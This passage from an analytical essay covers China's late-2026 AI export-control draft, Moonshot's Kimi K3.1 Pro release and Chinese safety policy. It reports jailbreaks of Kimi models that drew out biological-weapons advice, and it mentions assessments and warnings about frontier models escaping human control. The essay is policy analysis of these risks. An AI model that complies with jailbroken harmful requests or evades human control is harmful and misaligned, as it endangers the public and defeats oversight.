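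The Kimi case better distinguishes the two motives. A model that gives weapons advice to a stranger abroad does not spread criticism of Xi, cause unrest in a Chinese city or escape from its operator, and its popularity helps Chinese diplomacy. A government concerned mainly with its own security would be slower to act on that danger than on political content, although a released pathogen would also harm China. The binding rules in force in September 2026 fit that expectation, because they required companies to test chatbots for subversion but not for help with biological weapons.

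The framework is the best evidence on the other side. It states that users can strip the protections from open models and that no one can repair every copy. A document meant only to promote Chinese AI and discredit its American rivals would not have needed to include those points. TC260's specialists evidently understood the problem Kimi presented, but their committee could recommend a remedy and had no power to impose one.

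## Export controls, registered releases and a new Kimi model, October to December 2026

The Ministry of Commerce, unlike TC260, can use China's Foreign Trade Law to forbid companies to send a technology abroad. On 16 October 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 relate to AI, 12 to solar power and five to biomedicine.

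The draft matters for a company like Moonshot because it covers models leaving the country, while the 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered inside it. It could give the state a say before a developer publishes its next weights. But the ministries propose to treat open releases more leniently than most other transfers.

### What the draft would ban and restrict

A company could not export a banned technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. The three fields have 14 bans and 26 restrictions in total.

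Two of the AI entries concern hacking. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to evade defences that look for known samples. They would only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that attackers could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that it could endanger everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it. The lighter treatment of vulnerability tools is sensible, since defenders need them as much as attackers do.

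The spokesperson did not explain how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malware. Kimi K3 attempted every attack that British and American testers set it in July, but Moonshot sells it mainly for coding and office work. A broad reading of the ban could block exports of most leading Chinese models. But the ministry says that the great majority of AI technology will remain freely exportable, so it probably has specialised systems in mind.

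Other entries depend on a model's training data or intended users, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Whatever the model's size, a company could not export one trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's data laws, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data", the class below. The ministries would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The controls extend to the design of AI chips and to the fast connections between chips in large computing clusters.

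For large models in general, the draft sets numerical thresholds, which Rong (荣, 2026) lists in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. A model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it uses at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs (the figure presumably refers to training);
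- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 are all over the parameter limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is under the limit, but Rong places the model in the global top ten.

An agent technology is restricted if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, run at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools, with a minimum success rate in each case. Kimi K3 Swarm might be restricted under the 60-agent threshold, depending on how many agents it runs and how well they agree.

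In 2024 TC260 recommended registering AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning power. The draft sets such a threshold, but for export control rather than safety. It would require an export licence for a very large model that refuses every harmful request, but might not require one for a small model built for work on pathogens.

The draft's biomedicine section, which is separate from its AI entries, would ban exports of certain technology for disease-causing microorganisms. The spokesperson justified this ban on grounds of public health and national biosecurity. When explaining the AI entries, the spokesperson gave attacks on computer systems as the example of misuse and did not mention biological weapons.

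Public comments closed on 15 November. The official notice sets no date for the new catalogue, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the rules could be final before 2027, with guidance for companies to follow. No public report of a final version had appeared by early December. Until a final version takes effect, the bans and licences remain proposals, and only a temporary registration rule binds companies.

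### Why the ministries proposed it

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, before Mindgard first broke into the Kimi models in July. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the drafters kept adjusting the AI entries over several months as the industry changed. The drafters could have considered the jailbreak late in that process, but none of the published explanations mentions it.

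Rong traces the push for tighter rules to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its makers moved their headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus confirmed in August that it would remain independent. With the new catalogue, officials could cite a listed technology before a sale instead of trying to undo the sale afterwards.

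The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any particular country. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the state newspaper Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. In Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia sees the revision as a response to Western countries' own demands for control over key technologies. In June, for example, the US government had Anthropic temporarily bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models.

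The spokesperson also defended the controls on safety grounds, saying they would guard against misuse and keep AI under human control. The entry on malware fits that aim well, but those on chip design and computing clusters look much more like an effort to protect a commercial and military lead.

### Sending a model abroad and offering it online

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. It does if a foreign customer installs the model on a server in their own country, but not if they only send it questions through a Chinese website.

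| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software subscription | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
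| As a new open release | Export with an automatic licence |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

A bank in Brazil could therefore use the newest Kimi through Moonshot's API without involving the ministry. If the bank wanted to run an unpublished model of the same size on its own machines, Moonshot would have to apply for a licence. The bank could still download K3, because Moonshot has already published those weights.

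In July, officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, but the draft does not restrict online access. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government monitors transfers of sensitive technology more closely.

Treating transfer differently from online access is a reasonable safeguard against misuse, because a company can monitor a model only while it runs the service. But the exception for open releases removes much of the benefit. A company would need to file a full application to sell a restricted model to a single foreign bank, a known customer that a contract can bind, but would automatically get a licence to publish the same model for anyone to use, including criminals. The spokesperson described that procedure as close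 to "declare and export at once", which leaves no obvious time for a test.

The exception makes more sense as industrial policy. Open models attract foreign developers to Chinese technology, and because anyone can download them, no foreign rival gains exclusive use. The ministry also offers extra help with exports between members of WAICO, the organisation Xi announced in July. The ministry presents the exception as support for open-source innovation, and defenders do benefit from being able to inspect and run such models.

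*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网), reports that the controls exclude models that companies have already opened and that future open releases can get automatic licences. A new release above the thresholds would therefore still pass through the ministry, if only briefly. If officials later decide that some open models need a closer look, they could withdraw automatic licensing for a class of models.

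The automatic licence also seems to cover restricted cyber technology, because the spokesperson offered it for opening AI technology in general. A company publishing a powerful tool for finding software flaws might therefore need a licence but receive it at once. It presumably could not publish the banned malware technology, because banned exports cannot be licensed.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

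The registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses a Chinese technology for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The rule also covers deals already under way. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad. An English account, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), stresses that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models. The two companies had complied with a new requirement rather than gained new permission to enter foreign markets.

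The form mainly collects details of the trade, which the ministry lists as the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, its use and the expected value. The list does not include a safety test, a refusal rate or a description of what the model can do in biology or cyberattacks. Exporters decide for themselves whether the rule covers their technology. The announcement includes no waiting period or examination before the company goes ahead.

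The form suits a contract between two companies much better than an open release, such as a file on Hugging Face. Several of these entries have no natural answer for an open release, because the recipient is anyone with an internet connection, the destination is every country, and the price is often zero.

The ministry says it wants the information to understand demand for exports, improve its management and guard against potential risks. Advance notice could also be useful for safety if officials asked specialists to test large models that were about to go online, as British and American institutes tested K3 within a week. DeepSeek and MiniMax finished registering within six days of the rule taking effect, which left little time for such a test, and no account of their registration mentions one.

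Yuyuan Tantian argues that objective export rules need risk assessments that others can verify. It adds that testing a model for safety takes far fewer resources than training one, so a few leading companies need not be the only ones able to judge risk. This is a good argument for asking developers to attach a risk assessment when they register, which the published requirements do not ask for.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

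Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. Like K3, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's limit. Publishing the weights would license a listed technology for use abroad, so Moonshot apparently had to register first. No press account reports whether it did.

Moonshot deliberately made the new model worse at hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), also a Reuters report, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

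This protects an open model better than refusals do, because a jailbreak can bypass refusals but cannot extract skills the model never learned. Someone who has the weights could still train the missing skills into the model, but that takes data, computing power and expertise that a jailbreak prompt does not.

The reduction was modest. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards. It failed about twice as often as that version but still outscored K3, so anyone who downloads it gets a more capable hacking model than its predecessor.

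One reason may be how Moonshot built the model. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and removed cybersecurity data from parts of the process. Leaving such data out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned. General programming skill also carries over to cybersecurity, because understanding how code works helps with understanding how it fails.

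Moonshot's stated aim also allows a lot, because "absolute frontier" could mean either the best model of any kind or the best open model. Under the first reading, the company could publish almost anything, since the leading closed American models were ahead of it. The second reading is much stricter and would require Moonshot to compare each release with rivals such as GLM-5.3.

The cuts seem to have done little commercial harm. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index, 11 more than its predecessor. These results suggest that a developer can hold back some dangerous abilities without ruining a product, which weakens the excuse that safety measures would make a company fall behind its competitors.

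Neither Reuters nor China Daily mentions a comparable step for biology. The omission is notable because the dangerous advice in the BBC's report concerned biological weapons. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which had scored well on Agarwal's test of weapons-related biology. Biology data may be harder to remove than hacking data, because much of the biology that matters for weapons also matters for medicine. Moonshot could have taken such a step without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it did.

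Struppek and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI reported on 9 November that the new model, K3.1 Pro, could still be jailbroken. It refused almost every direct harmful request but complied with nearly all of them under the most effective attack.

### Other developers begin to publish more

Several Chinese companies took visible safety steps that autumn. In a Bloomberg Opinion column of 1 December, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) sees a change from the sparse disclosure that SemiAnalysis had found.

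Tencent went furthest, publishing an 81-page system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for its latest model, Hy4. The card included evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Alibaba introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

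Of these steps, Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest version closed is the surest protection, but it gives up the benefits of openness. Tencent's card lets outsiders judge the evidence. DeepSeek had already published V4 Pro's weights by the summer, so its assessment probably came too late to affect that release, but it could still inform the next one.

Thorbecke attributes the change to pressure from debates abroad and, increasingly, at home. The export draft may have added to that pressure, though it would not require any of these documents. Companies seem to have published them largely by choice and could choose to stop.

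### No public action on the Kimi case

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of any Chinese authority investigating the Kimi jailbreak, punishing Moonshot or ordering it to change a model. No outcome has been made public from the internal review that Moonshot began in September. The company's only known reply is the one it gave that month.

Officials may have acted privately. The CAC talks to AI companies regularly, and a phone call to Moonshot would leave no public trace. Moonshot may also have reported the problem to officials under the 2023 measures without making the report public, and a foreign user of Kimi has no way to find out whether either happened.

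Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four weeks after the BBC's report, but neither account of the launch describes it as a response to Mindgard. The company explained its changes in terms of cyber capability, and those changes did not address the weapons advice.

### Legislation and loss of control in November

The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The news site ifeng reported the statement under the title *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. According to Thorbecke, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng said that no company, industry or country could make AI safe alone.

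The statement is notable partly because the NDRC usually promotes the rapid spread of AI and helped to set the adoption targets for agents. Its call for safety law means that the demand no longer comes only from the regulators and security agencies that one would expect to favour control.

The effect on open models depends largely on how the drafters define a life cycle. The current rules apply mainly to services once the public can use them. A standard that also covered training and release could require developers to test for dangerous abilities before uploading weights. The gap would remain if the standard only required providers to manage their services from launch to retirement. The agency's announcement included neither the text of a law nor a date for one.

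Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, used stronger language the same month. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

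Sheehan's reading is somewhat persuasive because TC260 had already discussed loss of control and human survival, but in frameworks read mainly by engineers and companies. Qiushi, the Party's own journal, is written for Party officials, including many who will never read a technical standard. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, but two months later Qiushi published an essay describing much the same danger. An official can still believe in the danger and oppose the American remedy, and the essay places no duty on any company.

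Chinese research gives the warning some support. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of a loss of human control were already appearing and could be measured. These fall well short of a model escaping, but if a laboratory can measure them, a regulator could ask for the measurements before a model is released.

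Trump and Xi also discussed AI in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The official Chinese summary included one line on AI, about strengthening communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.
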